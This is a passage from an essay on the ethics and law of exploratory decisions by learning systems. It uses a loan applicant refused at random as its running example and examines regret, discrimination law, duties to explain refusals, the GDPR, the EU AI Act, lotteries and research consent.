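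They also show that a planner can't judge safety by averaging over the possibilities. For example, suppose a patient's infection responds either to every dose of a drug or to none, and the doctors think the two equally likely. A planner that averages these possibilities treats each dose as a fresh 50% chance, so it expects ten doses to work 99.9% of the time. The true figure is 50%, because if the first dose fails, so will the other nine. A patient may also be in danger even when the doctors know that a remedy exists, because they may not know which of two antidotes will reverse a reaction.

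*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two actions, one that brings high reward forever and one that brings low reward forever. The system can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot then reverse the outcome. The paper calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the system with a policy that has to start from the same states, including any disastrous ones the system has reached. By that measure, a system in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. A patient's death might therefore add nothing to the regret calculated for later decisions.

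Plaut and colleagues let the system ask a human mentor in unfamiliar cases, so that it can learn about a dangerous action without taking it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also leaves exploration to a mentor. Under Plaut and colleagues' assumptions, both the average regret (the shortfall from the mentor's performance) and the rate of questions approach zero as the number of decisions T grows. But the bound on average regret shrinks very slowly when each case has many features. With n features, the bound on total regret grows with T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10, the system needs about four million times as many decisions to halve the bound on average regret. Actual performance may be much better than this worst case, but the bound guarantees little for early patients.

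A single decision can cause irreparable harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that bandit proofs usually assume bounded rewards, which limits the expected regret from any one action. It drops that assumption, so the expected regret from a single action can be arbitrarily large.

The average can also hide the risk to one person. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a variation on Russian roulette to illustrate how the average over many runs can differ from the average along one long run. If each exploratory dose carries a 1% chance of irreversible harm, a hospital that gives one dose each to 50 patients will harm, on average, about one patient every two times it does this. A single patient who gets all 50 doses has about a 40% chance of being harmed.

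### What exploration adds to ordinary error

A policy that never explores also makes wrongful decisions, and may make many more of them. Suppose that 40% of the 40,000 people whom the lender's model would refuse would in fact repay. A greedy policy then turns away 16,000 good borrowers a year. If 85% of the people the model favours would repay, the 600 exploratory refusals include 510 good borrowers. A fixed rule can also discriminate without any randomness. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of a racist initial policy that rejects everyone in a demographic group.

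The objection to exploration is that the decision-maker knowingly departs from its own best estimate. Kannan and colleagues say it may be repugnant to give a patient a drug that current knowledge suggests is inferior, or even dangerous, to increase statistical certainty. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes exploration on individuals as sacrificing one person's well-being for the possible benefit of future people, and calls for more work on its ethics. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues considered such questions urgent because systems that experiment autonomously could affect transport and healthcare.

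A lender also knows that its model makes errors and that some ordinary refusals are therefore mistakes. But it doesn't know which ones, and it followed its best estimate for each applicant. When it refuses Ella at 0.9, it passes up a better decision that was available. The lender can identify her case from the log by comparing the decision with the estimate, even before it sends the letter. This makes an exploratory refusal harder to excuse than a model error, but easier to find and reverse.

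The size of the departure matters too. If a repaid loan gains the lender one unit and a default loses one, refusing an applicant with a 0.95 probability of repaying gives up an expected reward of 0.9. Refusing one at 0.51 gives up only 0.02, which makes the decision close to a tie. Both applicants are denied the whole loan, but the one at 0.51 has much less reason to say that the lender should have known better.

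Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) argue in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system learning by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. They add that this is unacceptable in many real settings, since a car can't run over pedestrians to learn not to. Designers can exclude a decision from the start if they know it is impermissible and can specify it, so the argument applies to dangers they haven't anticipated or can't describe.

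In some problems the system can avoid deliberate exploration. Kannan and colleagues proved that a greedy policy can learn well if rewards depend linearly on the data and the cases vary slightly by chance. Its total regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss approaches zero. If all the options share one set of unknown weights, the system needs no initial data. If each option has its own weights, as two drugs might, some patients have to receive each drug before the greedy policy can take over. The number of patients required doesn't increase with the number of later decisions, but with too few, the greedy policy can settle on the wrong option and keep losing reward at a constant rate.

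## Laws that an exploratory decision can break

A lender's system refused Ella at random despite an estimated 90% chance that she would repay. She has a reasonable complaint, but whether she has a legal claim depends on where she lives, whether the lender is a private company, and what reason it gave her. Lee and colleagues write that the legal status of reinforcement learning in areas such as credit assessment and insurance pricing "remains unclear", and they leave further legal analysis to others. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes designers of these systems as building things that "lack prior documentation in law and policy". Legislators and judges mostly had other kinds of decision in mind when they made the relevant rules, so applying those rules to exploration involves some guesswork.

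Private companies can generally turn people away for any reasons, even bad ones, that the law doesn't prohibit. Discrimination statutes don't list chance as a prohibited ground. A private lender that explores is therefore more likely to break a narrower rule, such as the duty to explain a refusal.

### Discrimination law in the United States

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and has no adequate justification. The main anti-discrimination statute for loans is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B.

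Ella's refusal is not disparate treatment if the system used epsilon-greedy exploration, because everyone the model favoured ran the same risk of being refused at random. Lee and colleagues point out that US fair-lending law has traditionally examined a model's inputs, and that inputs are even less informative when identical applications can get different answers. An examiner who checked the inputs would find nothing wrong with Ella's refusal, and would be right about disparate treatment.

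The risk is greater when the amount of exploration depends on a protected characteristic. Suppose a lender has few women in its records and gives every woman a larger exploration bonus. The lender is treating applicants differently by sex, even though the bonus helps women get loans. Lee and colleagues describe exploring wherever the model is uncertain as "meaningfully different from affirmative action", since any applicant with an uncertain estimate can benefit. This is a good defence if the bonus doesn't depend on group membership.

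The lender's motive matters too. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July, treats neutral criteria as unlawful only when a lender uses them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people who have it. Two lenders could therefore run the same code with different legal results. One might adopt an uncertainty bonus to find profitable borrowers it has been missing, while managers at the other write in an email that they want the bonus to raise approvals for Black applicants. That email would give a plaintiff evidence of intent, which is awkward for anyone who defends exploration mainly as a way to help excluded groups.

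The 2026 rule also restricts another way for lenders to explore. ECOA allows "special purpose credit programs", which can lend to a disadvantaged group on terms that would otherwise count as discrimination. A bank might have used one to lend to a minority group it knew little about and learn from the repayments. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programs. They can still design products for people with little credit history, and they don't need a special purpose program if they select borrowers on that basis alone.

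### The removal of the effects test

Exploration can have a disparate impact without any use of race or sex. Suppose a lender uses Thompson sampling and approves anyone whom the drawn model puts above 0.5. Two applicants each have an estimated repayment probability of 0.55. The plausible estimates for the first follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, because few past borrowers resemble her, while the standard deviation for the second is 0.02. The chance of refusal is

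$$P(\text{draw}<0.5)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5-0.55}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ is the standard deviation. This gives 31% for the first applicant and 0.6% for the second. If people from a minority group more often have unusual files, the lender will refuse its creditworthy members more often, although the method takes no account of the group.

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised claims of this kind under the "effects test". The lender could argue in response that its practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well. A lender that explored by refusing people would have struggled to argue this, because the semi-logistic policy, which explores only by approving extra people, would have given it the information it needed.

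The new rule removes the effects test from Regulation B and states that ECOA does not provide for it. The CFPB argues that the statute has none of the "effects-based" language that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination statutes, and that the earlier regulation was based only on legislative history. The rule followed Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

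Fair-lending groups and two companies that test credit models for bias sued in Washington in May 2026 over the revised ECOA rule. They argue that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic already covers effects, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Committee reports from both chambers in 1975 and 1976 support them by citing disparate impact as a way to prove credit discrimination. The statute's text alone better supports the CFPB, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

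Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* reports that the plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction and that the court has scheduled written arguments through 12 January 2027. Two other organisations filed a second challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). On 8 November, Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) still described the rule as in effect. If a court later overturns it, ECOA protects lenders who followed the rule in good faith while it was in effect. That protection covers only decisions made before the ruling, so a lender would have to change its exploration method promptly afterwards.

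An executive order can't repeal a statute, and disparate-impact claims remain available under other statutes. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. It had recognised them for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Private plaintiffs can bring these claims even if federal agencies stop pursuing them. A mortgage lender or employer that used Thompson sampling as in the example above would still need to justify the unequal refusals.

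### Finding a comparator in Europe

European law has its own versions of the two claims. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, one person is treated less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The other person is the comparator, and the words "would be" allow a claimant to rely on a hypothetical one. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

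Lee and colleagues argue that exploration could breach European non-discrimination law because it can give two people with similar data different outcomes. This argument applies to exploration rates that vary by group, but not to a uniform coin toss. To claim direct discrimination, Ella must find a comparator and connect the difference in outcome to a protected characteristic. She could point to hundreds of people with an estimate of 0.9 who got loans in the same week, but if she lost a fair draw, the draw explains the difference.

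A lender whose method affects groups unequally is in a harder position, because the EU still recognises indirect discrimination. The lender in the Thompson sampling example would have to show that its extra refusals were necessary. It could have explored through approvals alone, which counts against it, as it did under the American effects test. Once claimants establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none. A complete log of propensities would be useful evidence for either side, depending on what it showed.

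EU discrimination rules on access to goods and services, including credit, cover race and sex. The rules on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation apply mainly to employment, although many countries' own laws apply more broadly.

Lee and colleagues warn that even temporarily unfair decisions may conflict with non-discrimination rules, and that decisions made in the exploration phase can have direct legal consequences. A court hearing one loan applicant's claim would look at the decision she received. The lender might argue that exploration will make its decisions fairer in the long run, and later improvements for other applicants might help to justify the practice, but they would not give her the loan.

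### What reason could the lender give?

The clearest legal problem for exploratory refusals in American lending is the duty to explain them. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires a lender to notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The 2026 changes did not alter this duty.

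Suppose the lender has to write to Ella. Her short credit history didn't cause the refusal, because she passed, and an applicant with a longer one would have run the same risk. But the lender could still give it as the reason if it looked up the weakest parts of her file. Lenders often choose reasons in roughly this way. One method that the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed.

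The agency's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, rules this answer out. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and they may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Another comment covers lenders that combine a credit score with a loan officer's judgment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and the officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. Ella passed the scoring stage and was turned down at the random stage, so by analogy her reason must come from the random stage.

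The lender's best answer is to state the actual reason, for example, "Our system refuses a small number of qualified applicants at random to test its model, and it selected your application." This reason is specific, and the comments provide some support for giving it, because a lender must disclose a real reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

This defence has two problems. The comment on scoring systems also requires that the reasons "relate only to those factors actually scored", and a random number is not obviously a scored factor. If a court read that phrase strictly, the lender would have no lawful reason to give, because the true reason would not qualify and any other would be false. The second problem is that few lenders would want to send such a letter to each of the 600 people refused every year in the earlier example.

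A lender that uses Thompson sampling has a better argument. Suppose it refuses a self-employed applicant whose overall estimate is 0.55 because the model drawn that day counted self-employment heavily against her and scored her at 0.48. "Self-employed" accurately describes a factor in the decision, but the letter would still omit the draw. With a standard deviation of 0.10, she had a 69% chance of approval and was refused because of which model was drawn, so the draw looks like a principal reason too. If the lender processed the same application again, it might approve her or refuse her for a different reason.

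On a related question, the CFPB (2023) said in guidance on artificial intelligence and complex credit models that lenders could not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms when none of them accurately described the actual reason. That was the position of the agency's earlier leadership, but the regulation leads to the same answer without the guidance.

A lender that breaks ECOA is liable for the applicant's actual losses. Courts can also award punitive damages of up to $10,000 to an individual, or up to the lesser of $500,000 and 1% of the lender's net worth to a class. These sums would not ruin a large bank. But the lender's log would contain Ella's estimate, the decision and the propensity, so a false letter would be easy to expose in court.

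Exploratory approvals avoid most of this, because a lender doesn't have to give reasons to an applicant it approves. American employers, unlike lenders, face no general federal rule requiring them to tell applicants why they weren't hired.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the EU, the duty to explain comes largely from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

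In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

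An agency that explored by adding random variation to its scores could therefore be responsible for the refusals that followed, although it never lent money. The lender might not know that the score was partly random.

A lender would probably rely on the contract exception to justify an exploratory refusal. It could argue that it receives too many applications for staff to decide each one, and that a system for deciding them has to keep learning. This argument is reasonable for automation in general, but it fits Ella's case poorly, because refusing her did nothing to bring about a contract with her and whatever the lender learned would benefit later dealings with other people. Explicit consent would be a firmer basis if applicants had a real choice, which raises the same questions about consent as any experiment on people.

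Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right of access to their data, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in its 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

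For an ordinary refusal, that explanation might be that €300 more in monthly income would have secured approval. No change in Ella's data would have helped, because the system would have refused even a perfect applicant with the same 1% probability. This explanation is easy to understand, but it would also show her that nothing about her case had led to the refusal. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

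Both judgments concerned ordinary scoring. Neither decided whether a company may include chance in its procedure if it explains this honestly, so the GDPR may allow more exploration than these arguments suggest. A lender that hid the random component would be in a weaker position than one that disclosed it.

### Approvals that a lender may not make

A lender that explores only by approving applicants avoids having to explain random refusals, but some approvals are also unlawful. The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 allows a lender to provide a mortgage only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations under the loan. A directive adopted in 2023 extends this principle to consumer credit, with national rules applying from 20 November 2026. American mortgage lenders must determine, reasonably and in good faith, that a borrower can repay.

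Suppose a lender gives someone a mortgage purely to see what happens, even though its model puts their chance of repaying at 30%. The lender can hardly claim that repayment was likely, and the borrower may lose their home if they default.

The rules still leave lenders some room to explore. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan may break even only at a repayment probability of 80%. It would expect to lose money on an applicant at 70%, but it could plausibly describe repayment as likely. The directives don't translate "likely" into a percentage, so the lower limit of the lawful range is uncertain. The lender could explore somewhere below 80%, and would have a much stronger legal case at 75% than at 55%. A lender that breaks even at 50% would have almost no room to explore in this way.

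The lender might also defend an approval by relying on the upper end of its confidence interval. If it estimates an applicant's repayment probability at 0.45 ± 0.10, the true value might be 0.55, but it might equally be 0.35. A method that resolves this uncertainty in favour of lending is hard to reconcile with a rule that protects borrowers from loans they can't afford.

### When the decision-maker is the government

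Public bodies usually need better reasons than private companies do. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars without properly considering requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because an agency must consider the relevant factors and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

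Henderson and colleagues write that how this standard applies to agencies' algorithms is open to debate. Under one interpretation, decisions must rest on causes rather than chance correlations, even if those correlations predict well. Their example is the Social Security Administration, which uses an algorithm to identify disability claims that are likely to succeed so that staff can review them quickly. A court might have to determine whether the algorithm relied on impermissible factors, considered the required ones, and reached a reasoned decision.

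The regulation behind that programme reserves quick decisions for claims with a "high degree of probability" that the person is disabled. An exploring system might put a low-probability claim on the fast track to find out whether the model had underestimated it. The agency would learn something but depart from its own regulation. If the system instead kept a strong claim off the fast track at random, the claimant would wait longer. Either error is milder than an exploratory refusal of benefits, because a person still decides the claim.

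The Supreme Court came close to addressing random decisions directly in *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), which concerned a policy that determined which long-term residents facing deportation could apply for relief. The policy depended on a comparison between legal categories that had little to do with whether someone deserved to stay. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that if the agency had proposed to decide by flipping a coin, "we would reverse the policy in an instant". The government also argued that its approach saved money. She replied that low cost couldn't justify an arbitrary policy, since it would then justify coin flips as well.

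The case wasn't about coins, so these remarks are not binding, but an agency lawyer would have to deal with them. The best response is that a coin flip in *Judulang* would have served no purpose relevant to the decision, whereas exploration produces evidence that improves later decisions. Henderson and colleagues provide some support, arguing that the random component may allow an agency to measure the effects of a policy that nobody could judge beforehand. An agency could record why it needs the information, why it chose a 2% rate, and which decisions it excluded because the harm would be too great. Gilbert and colleagues propose "Reward Reports", which designers would write to explain such choices and update as evidence comes in. A report written before deployment would be more convincing than a justification lawyers produced after a lawsuit.

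This defence is much stronger when the agency has discretion, such as over which factories to inspect. But Congress requires Social Security disability benefits to be paid to people who meet the statutory conditions, so the agency may not withhold them even if it has a good reason to experiment.

Henderson and colleagues also point out that constrained learning, a common technical approach, fits these rules poorly. Some constrained learning methods meet their limits only on average, which may not be good enough for sensitive legal decisions. Others give the system a list of permitted actions, but public law often restricts the reasons for an action. An inspector may lawfully visit a factory because its emissions look high, but not because its owner criticised the government. A filter that checks only the proposed visit can't distinguish the two cases.

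### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and imposes the heaviest duties, short of a ban, on those classed as high-risk. Annex III's list of high-risk systems covers many of the decisions in which exploration could harm people. It includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness (except those used to detect financial fraud), select job applicants, decide on public benefits, or price life and health insurance, as well as some that police and courts use. The high-risk category also includes AI in products that already need safety approval, which in the 2024 text covered many medical devices.

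The duties for the Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. So in late 2026 a lender can't yet breach the high-risk rules, but discrimination law and the GDPR already apply.

Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for later operations. They must also take measures to deal with these influences, which the act calls feedback loops.

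Article 15's requirement to address feedback loops seems to restrict reinforcement learning, but it may also be an argument for exploration. A greedy lender that refuses all self-employed people and retrains on the resulting records has such a feedback loop, and lending to some of those applicants is one of the few ways to correct it. A developer could therefore tell a regulator that it explores to comply with Article 15. This argument supports exploratory approvals, but it does little to justify refusing Ella, because her refusal leaves the loop as it was.

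Developers must also state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the system goes against its own estimate in 1% of decisions, a figure measured with exploration switched off would be misleading. Developers must also assess the system before release. Later changes don't require a new assessment if they were planned and documented in the first one, so developers would be wise to specify there how far exploration can alter the policy. Article 14 adds requirements for the people who supervise these systems.

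The act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Among other safeguards, it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A lender that acted quickly could reverse most loan refusals, but a doctor could not reverse a drug dose once it had been given.

### Lotteries and random audits

The law already leaves some decisions to chance. The United States draws lots for its diversity visas, and courts choose potential jurors at random. Henderson and colleagues describe how Brazil began auditing local governments at random for corruption in 2003. A later study found that a predictive model could have caught nearly twice as much corruption, but random audits had the advantage that no municipality could count on escaping them.

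Some laws effectively require random sampling. US agencies that estimate their improper payments, for example, need statistically valid figures. Henderson and colleagues cite 2018 guidance recommending a margin of error of three percentage points or better at the 95% confidence level. With a simple random sample and a true rate near 50%, an agency would have to check about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}067$$

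payments. Many of them will look perfectly ordinary. The agency checks them anyway, because an estimate based only on suspicious payments would be wrong for the whole programme. Tax authorities use random audits for similar reasons.

These selections differ from Ella's refusal because chance determines only who is examined. In a random audit, the official applies the same rules as in any other audit, and someone whose records are in order owes nothing more. The audit takes time and causes worry, but it doesn't produce a false finding. In Ella's case, the lottery determined the result, after an examination that had gone in her favour.

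The visa lottery does decide who gets a benefit, but there are far more eligible applicants than visas, so most must be turned down, and none has a better claim under the programme's rules. The draw between Ben and Carla was of the same kind, since they had equal scores and only one loan was left. Ella's lender, however, had enough money for everyone it wanted to approve.

Scarcity also explains a traffic example that the Supreme Court used in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). An officer on a busy road can stop only some of the speeding drivers. A driver who gets a ticket can't win a constitutional equality claim merely by pointing to the others who drove past, because every speeding driver was already liable to a ticket. This reasoning wouldn't justify a system that fined a random sample of careful drivers to test its predictions, since those drivers had broken no law.

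Lawful lotteries also tend to be public, and entrants know that chance will affect the outcome. A lender could come fairly close to this model. It could announce that it sets aside 400 loans a year for applicants just below its usual cut-off, exclude anyone unlikely to repay, and draw names from the rest. Applicants who lost the draw would be refused, as they would have been without it, and the lender could truthfully tell them which parts of their applications had put them below the cut-off.

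Courts are much less tolerant when an official uses chance to avoid judging a case on its merits. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed Judge James Shull from office for misconduct that included tossing a coin to decide which parent a child would be with at Christmas.

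## Consent, equal treatment and the use of one person to benefit others

A lawful exploratory decision can still wrong the person it affects. Ella, whom the lender refused at random despite a 90% estimate, might complain that the lender used her to benefit other people, approved applicants with identical files, and never asked for her consent. Defenders of exploration have an answer to each complaint. Their answers are fairly convincing when a lender approves extra applicants or when doctors don't know which drug is better, but weak when a lender refuses someone like Ella.

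### One patient's loss and later patients' gain

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means to an end. A doctor seems to do this when she prescribes the drug she believes is worse so that she can learn about it. Her patient may agree that medicine needs the knowledge and still ask why he should risk a worse recovery to provide it.

The usual defence is consequentialist. Consequentialists hold that only outcomes matter, judged impartially. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write one version of the theory, rule consequentialism, as a search for the policy with the best results over time:

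$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,v(s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here v(s) is the value of a state of the world s, and γ is the discount factor, as in reinforcement learning, whose objective is almost the same. If γ is 0, only immediate results count, and the doctor should never prescribe the drug she thinks is worse. If γ is 1, a recovery in ten years counts as much as one today, so she may even have a duty to explore. Card and Smith see some appeal in the idea that people ought to improve their understanding of the world rather than only act on what they already believe.

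Suppose doctors think there is a 20% chance that a new drug cures five more patients in every hundred than the standard one, and an 80% chance that it cures five fewer. On average, each hundred patients who get it will have three fewer cures. If trying it on 500 people would settle the question, the expected cost is 15 cures. If 10,000 later patients then get whichever drug is better, the expected gain is

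$$0.2\times0.05\times10{,}000=100\text{ cures}$$

The trial breaks even at 1,500 later patients. If doctors will abandon both drugs before then, they shouldn't run it, even on consequentialist grounds.

The problem is that the 15 and the 100 are different people. Card and Smith point out that adding up well-being gives the same score to two worlds with equal totals, however unequal one of them is. They want a high standard for any policy that puts a definite burden on people now for a possible gain later. The objection is weaker when the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. Someone who gets a badly timed walking suggestion from HeartSteps today may get better-timed ones next month, but a patient who dies in a drug trial gets nothing from its results.

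Card and Smith raise three further doubts about random exploration. Somebody has to decide how much present harm a future benefit is worth, and the people who bear the harm rarely make that choice. Reinforcement learning tends to need a stable environment, a short list of actions, a clear reward signal and a lot of data, and they expect most areas of public policy to offer none of these. Finally, exploration can harm participants, since a loan that someone can't afford may ruin them. They make an exception for clinical trials, because people broadly agree on the goal of medicine, findings usually carry over from one patient to another, and established safeguards protect participants.

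Their second doubt is less damaging for lending than for most policy. A lender has two actions, a fairly clear signal in repayment, and often hundreds of thousands of files. But it lacks stability, because a recession can change who repays. A parole board has less data and a much vaguer idea of success.

The first and third doubts apply fully to lenders. A lender that defends its exploration by pointing to low regret hasn't given the consequentialist defence, because its regret counts only its own profit. An impartial measure would also have to count how a refusal affected Ella and how a default affected David, the applicant with an estimate of 0.45 who got a loan because the lender was exploring.

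One can also accept the defence within limits. Card and Smith treat deontological theories, which forbid some acts regardless of the good they would do, as constraints on the permitted actions or policies. One such constraint is never to refuse anyone the model rates favourably, which the semi-logistic policy satisfies while still learning.

### The same file, a different answer

Ella's second complaint appeals to individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) turned into a formal condition in *Fairness Through Awareness*. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the condition is

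$$|\pi(x)-\pi(x')|\le d(x,x')$$

where π(x) is the probability that someone with data x gets approved, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. Two people with identical data have a distance of zero, so their probabilities must be equal.

When Lee and colleagues object that exploration may violate individual fairness, they compare outcomes, but the condition compares probabilities. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, every applicant with Ella's file had the same 99% chance of approval, so the system treated them alike in Dwork and colleagues' sense. (Retraining can change an applicant's chances from one month to the next, but that happens to a greedy lender too.)

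The greedy policy does worse on this measure. It always approves someone at 0.501 and never approves someone at 0.499. The logistic policy that Kilbertus and colleagues tested has no such jump. Its probability of approval changes by at most a quarter of the change in score, so two applicants whose scores differ by 0.2 have chances within five percentage points of each other. It achieves this partly by refusing some applicants with positive scores. The semi-logistic policy approves all of those applicants, but the chance of a loan drops from 100% at a score of zero to 50% just below it. A lender could close that gap by doubling every chance below zero. Someone with a score of −1 would then get a loan 54% of the time instead of 27%, and the lender would make twice as many loans that it expected to lose money on.

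Individual fairness is a poor basis for either objecting to exploration or defending it. A lender that decided every case by tossing a coin would satisfy the condition. The result also depends on who chooses d, the measure of how different two people are, a weakness that Card and Smith note. If the lender counts an unfamiliar file as a real difference between two applicants, it can explore on one and not the other without breaking the rule. If it doesn't, Thompson sampling breaks the rule whenever two applicants have the same estimate but different amounts of data behind it.

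### When a draw is fair

Ella wants to know why chance should have played any part in her case. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome gave an influential account of when it should. On his account, some reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning that someone owes it to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, only one of them can receive it. A lottery gives each an equal chance, which partly makes up for the kidney that one of them won't get.

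Broome's account fits public benefits and medical care better than it fits private lending, because a bank may not owe anyone a loan. But it does explain why Ben has little to complain about after losing the draw for the last loan to Carla. Her claim was as good as any he had, whereas refusing Ella did not satisfy anyone else's claim.

Some researchers have recently argued for more randomness in algorithmic decisions. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) worry less about one firm rejecting someone for an arbitrary reason than about many firms using the same model, which can shut the same person out everywhere. If ten lenders use one scoring system and it wrongly rejects an applicant, all ten refuse her. If each lender instead approved her independently with a probability of 0.2, she would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one loan.

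*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on Broome's work. A system that ranks people by estimated need or merit and serves them from the top can give the whole good to a person scored 0.52 and nothing to one scored 0.50. If the margin of error is 0.10, nobody can confidently say that the first person has the better claim. A lottery that gives better odds to people with stronger estimated claims uses the estimates while allowing for their uncertainty.

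These arguments are useful to a lender that explores near its cut-off with a limited budget. If it lends to David at 0.45 ± 0.10 instead of someone at 0.52, the person it passes over may not have had a stronger claim than David. By the same arguments, it would be wrong to pass over someone at 0.90 ± 0.02 for David, whose claim is clearly weaker.

A fair lottery and an exploratory one can also set different odds. Under Thompson sampling, the two applicants with estimates of 0.45 had propensities of 0.3 and 0.01. If a person's claim to a loan depends on the estimate, they should have had equal chances. When money is short, Thompson sampling's odds are arguably the right ones if everyone above the threshold has a claim to a loan, because each applicant's chance of approval equals the probability that they really belong above it. This defence fails when the lender has plenty of money left, because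 the same rule still gives an applicant with a 69% probability of belonging above the threshold a 31% chance of being refused.

### Nobody asked Ella

When Ella applied for a loan, she consented to an assessment of her application, not to an experiment that might turn her down after she had passed. Medicine adopted strict rules on experimenting on people after terrible abuses. Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* in Issues in Science and Technology, traces these rules to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Taylor argues that AI companies now constantly experiment on people without comparable checks, and that those people often can't see it happening.

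Bird and colleagues applied the same tradition to systems that design and run experiments by themselves. Their talk used the three principles of the Belmont Report: respect for persons, which they explained as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimising risk to users; and justice, or distributing that risk fairly. They also warned that some common ways of reducing harm may not work well on such systems. *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), Microsoft's project page for this work, said that even scientists had hardly debated how these experiments are designed or how they affect people over the long term.

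In medicine, doctors need both a patient's consent and a good reason to offer the experiment. The standard reason is clinical equipoise, which Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, defined as real uncertainty in the expert community about which treatment is better. He contrasted it with theoretical equipoise, an exact balance of evidence that a single new result can upset. Under clinical equipoise, a doctor who leans towards one drug may still enrol patients honestly if her colleagues reasonably disagree.

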